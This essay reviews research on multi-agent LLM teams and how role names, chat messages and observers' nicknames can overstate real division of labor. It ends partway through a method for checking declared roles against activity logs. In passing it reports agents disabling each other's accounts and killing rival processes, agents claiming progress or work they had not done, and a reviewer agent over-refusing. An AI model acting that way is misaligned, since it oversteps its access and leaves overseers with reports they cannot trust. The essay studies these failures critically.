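This is strong evidence that agents with assigned roles produce different work from a single agent, but weaker evidence about the effect of the role prompts. Shen and colleagues compared teams with one agent, so the teams also had more agents, more messages and a different way of sharing information. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, kept all three agents and removed only their role instructions. When Shen and colleagues varied the structure, size and mix of roles across 90 consultancies, the gap in ethics did not depend strongly on any of them, so dividing a task into pieces may matter more than which agent gets which piece.

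The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly closed on two tasks, falling from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale for the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 for news recommendations because the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following teamwork instructions, such as sending emails in the right format.

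Adding simple reviews did not close the gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Their transcripts suggest that a designer should write shared constraints into every subtask instead of leaving them to one agent. Yang and colleagues' results suggest a related problem with giving agents the power to approve or refuse work. Their Reviewer blocked too many answers, while the coding agents approved changes they had good reason to question. Both were doing roughly what their role prompts asked.

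## Role names and chat messages as evidence of specialization

When nobody assigns roles, researchers need some other sign that agents have specialized. The easiest signs to collect are the names agents give themselves and the messages they exchange, but an agent can produce both without doing any other work. Researchers who rely on these signs may therefore count empty roles as real ones, where an empty role has a title or a manner of speaking but no distinct work.

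### 5,006 role names from eight agents

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues that capable agents do better when they choose their own roles. She reports more than 25,000 task runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. In her preferred set-up, Sequential, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, names a role for itself, and either contributes or sits out. The tasks are invented exercises, such as planning a company's move to a new security system.

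Groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names. In one set of ten tasks, 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 115 different names. Dochkina concludes that agents "reinvent their specialization for each task".

The count of role names shows only that the names changed. If one agent calls itself a security analyst and the next a cyber risk specialist, they add two names even if they write the same paragraph. An agent that gives the same advice under a new title each time adds one name per task. Groups of 64 agents produced 5,010 names, only four more than groups of eight. Eight times as many agents would probably cover more specialties, so the total may depend mostly on something else, such as the number of tasks.

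Dochkina also uses a Role Stability Index, which is meant to be high when agents keep their roles and near zero when they keep changing them. She reports that it falls to zero when agents choose their own roles. In another experiment, where agents build up skill profiles and receive matching subtasks, the index rises from 0.750 with four agents to 0.906 with 64, which she takes as a sign of stronger specialization. But for the same group sizes, she also reports that 75% and 91% of role names are unique, and cites this as evidence that agents keep inventing new roles. She gives no formula for the index, so a reader cannot tell whether these are two quantities that happen to agree or one statistic interpreted in two opposite ways.

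Dochkina does not report whether agents with different role names made different contributions. A researcher could probably check this from her logs, because each agent in the Sequential set-up produces its own output. They could hide the names and ask readers to match them to the contributions, or measure how far the contributions overlap, as Yang and colleagues did when they studied functional collapse. Dochkina scores only the team's solution, so her analysis would count a role name with no distinct work behind it as another specialty. Names alone may have little effect, since *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that professional labels gave GPT-4o-mini no advantage over having no role.

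### Better answers and agents that sat out

Dochkina's evidence that the Sequential set-up produces better answers is stronger. She compared it with a Coordinator set-up, in which one agent assigns everyone's role and the others then work in parallel. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on complex tasks, Sequential teams scored 0.875 and Coordinator teams 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The advantage was about 12% for two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. A similar gain in three models is unlikely to be luck. A separate model graded the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, and Dochkina acknowledges that such a judge may favor long answers.

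However, the two set-ups differ in the information agents have as well as in who chooses the roles. A Sequential agent can read and build on its predecessors' finished work, while agents working in parallel can't. Dochkina attributes the advantage to this information. An agent that corrects the previous agent's draft may improve the answer whatever role name it chooses.

A smaller comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of letting agents choose their roles. With eight agents in a free-form set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5 did worse with free choice, scoring 0.519, compared with 0.574 for fixed roles. Dochkina infers that agents need a certain level of ability to benefit from choosing. Results from two models are weak evidence for such a threshold, and Claude's gain was small.

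Abstention is better evidence of an agent's behavior than its role name, because it shows whether the agent contributed at all. In one experiment, 60 agents did not contribute under Sequential, and 38 of them chose to withdraw. Under the other set-up, the coordinator excluded all 60 agents that did not contribute. (A caption in the same paper gives the voluntary share as 38%, which would be about 23 agents.) At least some agents can evidently decline a role instead of claiming one they don't fill. With 256 agents, about 45% sat out, and answer quality did not fall.

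Dochkina interprets this as self-assessment, with agents recognizing that they have little to add. To test that, she would have to make the abstaining agents contribute and see whether the answer improved. Her figures on weaker models are also hard to reconcile with her claim that models below the threshold abstain too much. GLM-5, her example of such a model, abstained only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude. An agent's abstention also doesn't show whether the remaining agents did different work from one another.

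### Orders in a chat without tools

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models into a group chat to study roles in conversation. Most groups discussed a fictional plan to build a food delivery app in three months for €50,000. The system prompt gave each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. The experiment produced 13,786 messages over 208 runs.

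Two more models labeled every message, and El Kandoussi kept a label only if both had applied it. A message counted as leadership if it assigned a task to another named agent, and as agreement if it named an agent and agreed with that agent. It counted as technical if it mentioned at least two specific technologies, as "phatic" if it had fewer than 15 words and no substance, and as "meta" if it commented on the conversation. A sixth label marked responses to an agent that had crashed. A human who labeled 609 messages agreed with one of the models fairly well, though less so on meta messages.

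El Kandoussi then compared how often each agent's messages received the first five labels, using cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b are lists of two agents' rates. The similarity is 1 if the agents used the five kinds of message in the same proportions and 0 if they had no kind in common. It averaged 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. When agents in mixed groups saw one another's real model names, it rose to 0.77, and with an empty system prompt it rose to 0.89.

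This is good evidence that different models talk differently in a group, although the same-model comparison used only one model. El Kandoussi argues that the differences arise from interaction, because only 4.2% of messages from agents working alone received any of the five labels, compared with 64.3% in groups. That comparison is partly circular, because two of the labels require assigning a task to a teammate or agreeing with one by name, which an agent working alone cannot do. The fall in technical messages from 39% in groups to 4% for agents working alone is more informative, because an agent can still name two technologies without teammates.

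The agents talked as if they had jobs. One told another to "finalize the Stripe integration by Thursday", which would mean connecting the app to a payment service. Others allocated the budget, set timelines or confirmed that they were free for a meeting every Friday. They had no evident means of doing most of this. El Kandoussi describes a text chat with no tools, shared files or code to edit, and a standard run ended after 11 rounds, so the Thursday deadline would never arrive.

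Agents could do some of the work in the chat itself, such as choosing the app's programming languages or drafting its budget, and someone could assess those contributions. But the leadership label applied to any order given to a named agent, whether or not anyone could carry it out. No agent could integrate payments, for example, so no one could have told from the record whether an agent assigned that role was diligent or idle.

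The same problem affects El Kandoussi's findings on crashes. One agent ran on a retired model and returned only error notices. The other agents responded to its absence 13 times in the 21 baseline runs. They only noted it eight times, took over its work twice, and reassigned the work three times. El Kandoussi suggests that such groups have some built-in tolerance for failure, but an agent that takes over work in this chat has only announced that it will.

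El Kandoussi acknowledges not examining task performance, yet concludes that the study challenges the need for complex role descriptions to achieve "functional specialization". The messages support the narrower claim that agents can take different parts in a conversation without being told to.

### Differences that conversation hides

The six agents in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) had far more to do. They ran for about twelve weeks with lasting memory, access to online services and an operating budget, but no assigned tasks. The agent uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, liv made animations out of text characters, and sami wrote essays and collected 20 of them in a book, which a stranger bought for $5.

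The researchers tested whether the agents were becoming distinct by converting their texts into numerical vectors, which place texts with similar content close together, and calculating a silhouette score. For each text, this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the same agent's other texts and b is its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent. A score near 1 means each agent's texts form a separate cluster, and one near 0 means the clusters overlap.

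The score for text that agents produced without an incoming message rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. The score for their Discord conversations stayed near zero throughout. Someone who read only the Discord messages might have thought the agents were interchangeable, although one was composing music and another was writing a book. Readers of El Kandoussi's chats could make the opposite mistake and think the agents were specialists when none of them could do the work.

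Masumori and colleagues caution that their score reflects what each agent is concerned with and does, not a stable personality. The compositions, animations and essays exist in this case, but the score alone doesn't prove that an agent did any work, because an agent that wrote for weeks about music it never composed would stand out just as clearly.

The cause of the agents' divergence is less clear. They ran on four families of models and started at different times. The researchers also changed the system along the way, for example by removing an instruction that the agents had no independent goals. The choice of model can't explain all of the divergence, since sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent could also rewrite the files that described its identity and policies, which it reread whenever it woke, so an early interest could have reinforced itself.

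Masumori and colleagues also assign the agents social roles, based on how often they mentioned and replied to one another on Discord. They call sami the hub because others addressed it most, liv the connector because it addressed others most, and nyx peripheral. These counts can't show whether liv connected anybody, because they treat an ignored message the same as one that led to a joint project. As the first agent, sami also had the most time to accumulate mentions.

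### A lock-in score of 0.972

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that logged both what agents said and what they did. The 18 agents, two families of six and six unrelated agents, formed a village that produced three goods over 30 rounds. In each round, the agents made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their labor. Each agent then made a binding choice, such as spending 60% of its labor on good A, and the software calculated its output.

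These logs could expose an empty role, as when an agent proposes to produce A and then produces B. Ji and colleagues use them mainly to study influence. They score an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final choices match its proposals for them. This score is more informative than a count of mentions because ignored proposals lower it, though a teammate may already have been planning the choice that was proposed. It leaves out an agent's proposals for itself, which are needed to check whether the agent did what it announced.

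Ji and colleagues' main evidence for a division of labor is a "lock-in" score, which reached 0.972 when all agents started with equal skills and 0.985 when groups started with different ones. The score barely changed in the later rounds. They conclude that the agents developed stable, specialized roles without central coordination.

The paper defines lock-in both as the cosine similarity between an agent's skills and its preferences for consuming the three goods, and as the similarity between its skills and the way it divides its labor. Neither definition compares one agent with another. Under the first, a high score means that agents are good at producing what they like to consume, which could be the same good for every agent. Under the second, an agent that is equally skilled at producing all three goods and splits its labor equally among them scores a perfect 1, although it is a complete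 generalist. If all 18 agents did this, the village would also score 1 but have no division of labor.

Under the second definition, the score can also rise when an agent's behavior does not change. In each round, an agent's skill at producing a good increases by the share of labor it spends on that good. Suppose an agent starts with a skill of 2 in each good and always spends 60% of its labor on A and 20% on each of the other two. After 30 rounds, its skills are 20, 8 and 8, and its lock-in has risen from about 0.87 to about 0.997 because its skills are now closer in proportion to its labor.

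Ji and colleagues also tested simpler agents, without the modules for emotion, moral judgment and social identity. With DeepSeek-V3, these agents' lock-in over the last five rounds was 0.979, slightly higher than the full agents' 0.971. They infer that language models tend to specialize even without these modules. The rule for skill growth offers a simpler explanation, at least if they used the second definition. They report the same scores for GPT-4o-mini as for DeepSeek-V3 on this measure and several others, so it is unclear whether the two models provide independent evidence.

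Another measure in the paper, late labor concentration, is better suited to finding specialists. It uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to show how unevenly an agent divides its labor among goods in the last fifth of the rounds. An agent that splits its labor equally scores zero. To establish a division of labor, someone would also have to check that different agents concentrated on different goods.

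### Apples, river visits and soup

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) studied what agents did in three cooperative games. In one of them, Cleanup, seven agents share a river that collects dirt and an orchard whose apples regrow only while the river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing directly. The agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and chose from a menu of feasible actions, such as eating an apple or cleaning a patch of dirt. Each had a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusted for that agent alone. Training rewarded all the agents for the team's total.

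No prompt assigned any agent a role. After training, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three ate none, and one barely moved. The agents that ate none could have been idle, so the researchers also mapped where the agents went. The three that ate apples stayed in the orchard, and the three that ate none stayed along the river. A count of cleaning actions would have been more direct evidence of cleaning, but the orchard would have stopped producing apples if no agent had cleaned.

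This is much better evidence of specialization than a role name, because if an agent hadn't done the work of its role, the gap would have been visible. But Mao and Perrault checked only one training run to see which agent took which role. The three eaters' apple counts also add up to at least 171, while the team averaged about 93 apples per episode, so the individual counts can't describe a typical episode.

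In Overcooked, two agents cook and deliver onion soup. The researchers used one kitchen, in which each agent could reach everything it needed. The trained team delivered 6.8 soups on average, even though one agent chose to wait about 72% of the time. The other chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later steps. Neither used the counter to pass anything to its partner.

Mao and Perrault then tested each agent alone in the kitchen. One delivered four soups and the other two. Each could do the whole job without the other, so the team's reward had overstated how much the agents cooperated. Neither agent matched the team's average on its own, so the test doesn't show that the second agent was useless.

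In a second kitchen, one side held the ingredients and the other held the pots and the serving window. The trained team delivered 7.57 soups on average. Each agent working alone delivered none, which was inevitable because no agent could reach everything. The team's deliveries are stronger evidence than the solo results, since each one required a handoff.

The agents' words were less reliable than their actions even in these games. An Overcooked agent had to state how far along the soup was each time it chose an action. In one logged decision, an agent reported "cooking" when both pots were empty, but sensibly put its onion into one of them.

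Actions can mislead an observer too. In the third game, Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches, and a patch dies if they strip it bare. Untrained agents destroyed all six by about the halfway point. After training, roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited, and about 2.5 patches survived to the end. An observer who counted only apples would have thought the waiting agents were idle, like the second cook, when their restraint was keeping the patches alive.

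### From trained agents to prompted ones

The Cleanup result doesn't show that prompted agents would divide the work the same way. Without training, the same model with the same menu collected no apples. A team that trained with one shared adapter averaged 0.1, because a single set of weights could not sustain both cleaning and eating. Copies of one prompted model also share all their weights and differ only in their prompts and memories.

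Training also gave small accidental differences between agents many chances to grow into roles. Whenever a team scored above average, the update made each agent more likely to repeat its choices from that game, so an agent that happened to clean in a successful game could drift toward cleaning. A prompted agent's weights don't change as it works, so it can carry a role forward only in text, such as its memory file. Text can be enough, as sami and uro suggest, but the role can also be lost when that text is summarized.

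Even private adapters did not guarantee specialization. When the trained agents had to write out their actions instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the one that ate most changed from episode to episode. The roles therefore depended on the menu as well as the training. The models also had at most about four billion parameters, so larger prompted models may divide labor where these could not. Because the agents never announced roles to one another, the experiment can't show whether announcing a role leads an agent to do that work.

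The solo test is easier to transfer because it requires no training. A researcher can give one prompted agent the whole task, with the same tools and budget, and compare its results with the team's.

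## Roles named by observers

Most people who hear about a team of agents read an observer's account instead of the logs, and the observer has already decided that one agent led and another slacked off. The observer goes through a long record or a summary of it, picks the episodes that seem typical, and gives the agent the name of a role that fits those episodes. This attributed role can mislead even if every episode behind it happened.

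### Nicknames from the first fundraiser

AI Village's 30-day fundraiser in 2025 produced 60 hours of footage on five channels, four for the agents' computers and one for the chat. According to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*, the team summarized this material automatically, read the high-level reports and drew four general observations: the agents collaborated with moderate success, met a somewhat hostile internet, set priorities badly and were slow to understand their own situation. The team also gave each agent a nickname for its "most typifying behavior", but did not explain how it chose that behavior.

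| Agent | Nickname | Main episodes behind it | What the nickname describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The Champ | Set up a donation page, tweeted, answered questions from the public, sent a press release | Results, compared with the other agents' |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The Aspirant | Tried similar things with less success, refused an upgrade and promised to grow | A temperament |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Our File Sharing Savior | Got a banner image to the other agents through LimeWire | One result |
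| GPT-4o | Please Sleep Less | Paused itself on successive days | Inactivity |
| GPT-4.1 | Please Sleep More | Wrote incorrect reports and unused documents | Unhelpful activity |
| o1 | The Reddit Ambassador | Collected karma until Reddit suspended it | A claim and an attempt |
| o3 | The Artist | Made images and shared them | A result |

o3, the Artist, made the campaign's images, but o1, the Reddit Ambassador, never got to post where it wanted to. Someone who saw only the names could easily assume that both had done the work their names describe.

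GPT-4o's nickname describes what it did, but the team also called it "the slacker", which suggests a character flaw. The team never found out why GPT-4o kept pausing, and a fault in its scaffold could have caused the same behavior.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably deserved its title, since it alone kept up a social media campaign. But it was also the only agent present for all 30 days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived on the 23rd. An agent with a month in the Village has more chances to do something memorable than one with a week, so comparing results per day would be fairer.

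Hindsight also affects the names observers give to roles. The team wrote its recap after Reddit had suspended o1's account, so the hours spent collecting karma look like a doomed attempt. They would look like patient preparation if the account had survived and brought in donors.

Automatic summaries can also misstate who did what. A summarizer can copy an agent's statement "I'll take Reddit" directly, but it has to work out from many screens of clicking that little happened on Reddit afterwards. Errors in agents' reports can carry over into a summary too. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote incorrect reports about what the other agents were doing, and a summarizer that relied on them would have repeated the mistakes.

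The team illustrated its general observations with striking examples but gave no counts. To show that agents misunderstood their situation, it described Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafting a thank-you email to donors and then making up the address. The observation may well be right, but the example doesn't show whether such things happened daily or twice in a month.

### Tags for specialists

A model can act as the observer and apply one list of labels to every agent, which is more consistent than choosing nicknames. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built a grid world that starts with 20 agents. The agents eat to survive, live for at most 100 steps, have offspring and leave written notes that later agents can read. After a run, a Claude model that the researchers call the AI Anthropologist reads and tags each agent's log.

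The tag "specialization" means "Specializing on the same role or task repeatedly", and "role switching" means systematically alternating between roles depending on context. A group can get the tag "division of labor" if its agents have complementary and stable roles. None of these definitions includes a threshold, such as the share of actions an agent must devote to one task.

The logs contain actions as well as messages, but the researchers require the model to support every event or behavior with an exact quotation from a message or a note, and to leave out anything it can't quote. This guards against invention, but it also favors agents that write more, because an agent that gathered food without ever writing a message or a note would leave nothing to quote. The rules for specialization and role switching are looser: the model picks these tags from a list and adds a one-sentence comment,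 and it doesn't have to provide a quotation, a time span or a confidence rating.

In a second pass, Claude checks the event and behavior tags against the log, but the audit prompt does not cover specialization or role switching. The researchers say they compared the Anthropologist's analyses with human assessments, but they report no agreement figure for these tags. They also acknowledge that a model can misclassify events. The published counts therefore show how often Claude labeled agents as specialists, but not how many of those agents did different work from their neighbors.

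The examples of division of labor in *TerraLingua* are mostly text that assigns roles. In one community, the agents wrote a guide that suggested exploration for agents with high openness and route planning for conscientious ones. In it, they credited one agent, being2, with a "focus on safety". Each agent's prompt included its scores for openness, conscientiousness and other traits, so the guide may have repeated what the agents had been told about themselves. On average, 40.6% of the agents in a community read a given note from that community, compared with 6.0% of agents outside it. A guide could have influenced the group, although the agents who read it may not have followed its advice.

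The researchers also grouped agents into communities by all their interactions over a run of up to 3,000 steps, so members of a community may not have been alive at the same time. A forager and a record keeper who lived 1,000 steps apart could seem to have complementary roles without ever sharing a task.

Groups received the fewest division-of-labor tags when agents could write notes but not read them. The researchers infer that shared notes help agents divide their work, which is plausible. But agents also use notes to assign roles to one another, so when nobody can read the notes, the Anthropologist may have less talk about roles to tag. Counting each agent's actions would help distinguish between these explanations.

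### Farmers, guards and converts

An older simulation, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), from the company Altera, compared role labels with actions. The researchers put 30 agents with identical personalities in a village in the video game Minecraft for 20 minutes. All the agents aimed to survive and build an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent wrote itself a goal, such as "Focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply for the village." Afterwards, GPT-4o read these goals in rolling sets of five, each covering less than a minute, and named a role for each set.

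GPT-4o labeled agents as farmers, miners, guards and explorers, among other roles, and most agents kept their roles. The goal prompt encouraged this by telling agents to keep the same goal unless they had none or had already achieved it. But agents without the module that tracks what others are doing did not settle into lasting or varied roles. If those agents had the same instruction, the instruction can't explain the whole result.

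The choice of name was sometimes arbitrary. GPT-4o called one agent an engineer because five of the agent's goals in a row were to develop advanced farming techniques, such as an automated farm. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that "farmer" would also have fit.

The researchers then counted what agents in each role did. Artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, and fishers made fishing rods and boats. Most types of action were performed mainly by agents in one role. GPT-4o had named the roles using only the agents' stated goals, so this is good evidence that those goals guided their actions.

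The comparison of roles with actions is weaker evidence that the agents did the jobs. A fisher that makes a rod may not have caught any fish, and the typical actions of guards were making fences and an iron pickaxe. GPT-4o labeled some agents builders, although the published goal prompt told agents that they could not build and should not choose to be builders. The researchers adjusted their counts for how common each action was, so a rare action can look characteristic of a role even if agents in that role spent little time on it. They describe the comparison as covering three simulations in one part of the paper and a single simulation in another.

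In an online discussion of the AI Village, one participant objected that reporting on Altera's agents was greatly exaggerated. This person wrote that the agents took very high-level actions through a scaffold and looked very incapable on video. Nobody in the discussion answered the objection. Ahn and colleagues name the agents' lack of vision and spatial reasoning as their main limitation, and say that it held back joint work such as building. The objection doesn't invalidate the comparison of roles with actions, because clumsy agents can still choose different tasks. But if the scaffold turns a high-level decision into all the steps of making a fence, the finished fence is weak evidence of the agent's skill as a guard.

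The same researchers used a much cruder label to study religion. In a simulation of 500 agents, 20 were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The researchers counted any other agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Agents could move up this scale but not down, so an agent that told a priest it would never become a Pastafarian would have permanently counted as a direct convert.

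### Founders on Moltbook

Observers gave agents grander roles on Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened on January 28, 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. However, people could prompt their agents to post, and a security flaw let them post directly as any agent, so anyone who called an agent the founder of a religion was assuming that it had started the religion on its own.

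*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human influence. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, to browse and perhaps post. A person who prompts an agent makes the intervals between its posts less regular. For every account with at least three posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of these intervals, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Li took a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and a value above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 accounts, 26.5% fell in the autonomous range and 36.8% in the human range.

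Li then looked at the accounts that had started six viral phenomena. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but these six cases don't support so strong a conclusion. More than a third of all classified accounts had irregular timing, so four drawn at random would include at least three irregular ones about one time in seven.

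Li has better evidence that the timing measure detects people. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the measure correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with signs of human influence in the posts' content. Technical faults or a configured personality could also make an agent's timing irregular.

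A human prompt doesn't show who did the work. If a person tells an agent to start a religion, and the agent then writes the scripture and answers the religion's followers, the agent has done much of a founder's work, but observers would be wrong to say that it chose the role.

Observers also thought Moltbook was more organized than it was. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than continuing a longer exchange, and that agents rarely commented on the posts of agents that had commented on theirs. Four accounts, apparently run together, wrote 32% of all comments. Moltbook had more than 2,200 topic communities within days, but a community's name is no better evidence of joint work than a role's name.

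### Agents as observers

Agents also attribute roles to themselves and each other. In its history of the Village, Claude Opus 4.5 called the search for a nonexistent document a formative moment. It inferred a temperament from one memorable episode, as a human writer might. Agents who read the history could take that temperament as a fact about themselves.

Agents can also misdescribe their actions while performing them. One agent in *TerraLingua* announced that it was moving to collect high-value food, "continuing to support our shared resource pool". In that world, an agent that steps on food eats it immediately, and only that agent gains the energy. Collecting the food would have helped the group only if the agent had later given some of the energy away. Another agent left a note called an energy sharing hub, with the instruction to activate it to transfer energy, but notes in this world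 are plain text and cannot be activated.

Agents that misjudge each other's roles may act on the mistake. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Although none had been assigned the role of saboteur, the agents responded by disabling each other's accounts and writing scripts to kill competing processes. Some groups worked out that their instructions conflicted and agreed on a truce, as happened in 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5.

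### Performance and work

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) suggests thinking of a dialogue agent as playing a character. People can then describe its behavior with familiar words such as "belief" and "goal" while remembering how unlike a human the system is.

They warn that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor studies a part in advance and a language model doesn't commit to one. They instead compare the model to a performer in improvisational theater. The model maintains a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. A "role" in this account is a character, whereas a role in a team is a share of the work. An agent may do that work or leave it undone whatever character it plays, so it can play a fundraiser without raising funds.

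On the role-play account, a model playing a chief technology officer will tend to report progress, as Ash did at HurumoAI, whether or not it has done the work. The fluency of such a report is therefore poor evidence that the work was done.

An agent that is only playing a role can still have real effects when a scaffold connects the model's text to tools. If an agent writes to a donor because a fundraiser would do that next, and the scaffold sends the email, the donor receives it. The images that o3 made for the campaign existed whether or not it was playing the role of an artist. The agents in Anthropic's experiment locked each other out, though they may have been playing out a familiar story of sabotage.

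The account also suggests that a label can help bring about what it describes. If a nickname enters an agent's memory file, it becomes part of the context the agent's next words have to fit. An agent that keeps reading that it is the Artist may make more images, and an observer would then take those images as confirmation of the name. Nobody has tested this with the Village nicknames. o3's early note that it was in charge may have had a similar effect.

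### "Learned to specialize"

Expert observers can also describe agents as specialized without publishing figures to support the claim. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 45 agents searching for security flaws "learned to specialize in particular types of vulnerability discovery". The agents shared a forum and had 15 open-source projects to search.

Anthropic reports that the group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Agents working independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found flaws at similar rates.

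None of these figures describes an individual agent. A group of 45 generalists could also have found 266 flaws, and the small overlap is between the group and the independent agents, not between members of the group. In a separate experiment on building a game, Anthropic did measure how much agents worked on each other's files.

A count of the flaws each agent found, sorted by type, would be direct evidence. It would need careful interpretation, because 266 flaws among 45 agents is only about six each, few enough that some agents would seem to favor one type by chance. Anthropic has seen the logs and may well be right, but it has not published a measurement to support its remark.

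An observer's nickname for an agent is still useful if it leads someone to check something specific. "The Artist" implies that o3 would keep making images, but in its next project o3 took charge of organizing an event. The nickname therefore fits o3's work in the fundraiser but not o3 in general. "The Aspirant" is much less useful because it would fit almost any record of effort and failure.

A label is also easier to test if the observer writes it down before seeing all the evidence. Suppose the observer notes, halfway through a search for security flaws, that one agent specializes in memory errors. The flaws the agent finds in the second half could then show that the label is wrong. If the observer waits until the end and names each agent after the type of flaw it found most often, every agent will look like a specialist.

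## Testing a claimed division of labor against activity logs

To check whether a team of agents divided its work as announced, an observer needs a list of what each agent declared and a separate list of what each agent did. The observer can then count how often the two agree and calculate how much agreement to expect by chance. In an invented example, four agents are raising money for a charity. On Monday each agent declares a role in the chat, with A taking outreach, B design, C the donation page and D tracking. By Friday the team has completed 100 actions.

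### Recording the declarations

For each declaration, the observer copies the agent's exact words and the time, and notes whether a teammate confirmed or objected. If A withdraws from outreach on Wednesday, the observer records that too. The observer must also decide what each role covers before opening the action log. One possible rule is that finding a donor's address counts as outreach, but formatting a list of addresses counts as tracking.

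Work counts as evidence for a declared role only if it was done after the declaration, because a role announced afterwards just describes work already done. The times of the declaration and the work should come from a record that the agents can't edit. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who built applications with coding agents and had to write a dated specification before each piece of code. One team rewrote its repository's history to backdate its specifications. The researchers looked for such changes in GitHub's own activity record, which lists every forced overwrite.

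### Coding the actions

*Teams Without Teams* (Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien, 2026) measures teamwork from the edit histories of Wikipedia's medical articles. The method requires a log showing who performed each action, when, and on what object, as well as the type of action and the earlier contribution it built on. For agents, the log should also include the outcome, because their attempts fail so often.

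One log is rarely enough to test a claimed division of labor. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that new features made up 54.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, while its direct commits included more bug fixes than human commits did in the same projects. Someone who read only one of these logs might call Claude Code a feature builder or a maintainer, depending on which one they read. For the fundraising team, an observer would need at least the sent mail, the website's edit history and the shared drive.

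Someone who has not seen the declarations should then sort the actions by task. A coder who knows that agent A claimed outreach may count a borderline spreadsheet as outreach. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not, and estimated that effects were about 27% larger without blinding. The paired experiments may have differed in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, but hiding the declarations takes little effort. It also requires removing clues such as an email signature that reads "Head of Outreach".

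In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) applied blind coding to messages from a team of agents that ran experiments at a US national laboratory. Two raters labeled each message without seeing who had sent it. The raters were the same Claude model with differently worded prompts, so they could make the same mistakes. To check for this, the researchers compared samples of the raters' labels with labels from human annotators and two OpenAI models.

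Coders should not fill gaps in the log with the agents' own accounts. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents' judgments about responsibility were largely unrelated to how much they had compromised with their partners. People's accounts can be unreliable too. Pinto and colleagues found no association between how much code students said they had written and what they declared in their own commits.

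Each action also needs a code for its outcome: completed, failed or, if the log records a barrier, blocked. Attempts can far outnumber successes. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, one run produced 2.4 million job requests, but the system accepted only 117.

Repeated successful actions can also inflate a count. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that correctly calculated an average profit, then reread the same file and repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. A coder should count all of those calculations as one result.

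If a coder finds no trace of some work, the search may have missed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, looked on the wrong blog and denied that Claude Opus 4.5 had answered a reader. Before recording that an agent did nothing, the coder should check that the same search finds work known to exist.

### Follow-through and coverage

Let n(a, t) be the number of completed actions by agent a on task t, and let d(a) be the task that a declared. Then

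follow-through(a) = n(a, d(a)) / Σₜ n(a, t)

coverage(a) = n(a, d(a)) / Σ_b n(b, d(a))

where the sum in the second formula runs over all agents b, including a. Follow-through is the share of an agent's work that falls within its declared role. Coverage is the share of all work of that kind that the agent did. For the invented team, the counts are:

| Agent | Declared role | Outreach | Design | Donation page | Tracking | Total | Follow-through | Coverage |
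|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outreach | 2 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 20 | 10% | 7% |
| B | Design | 1 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
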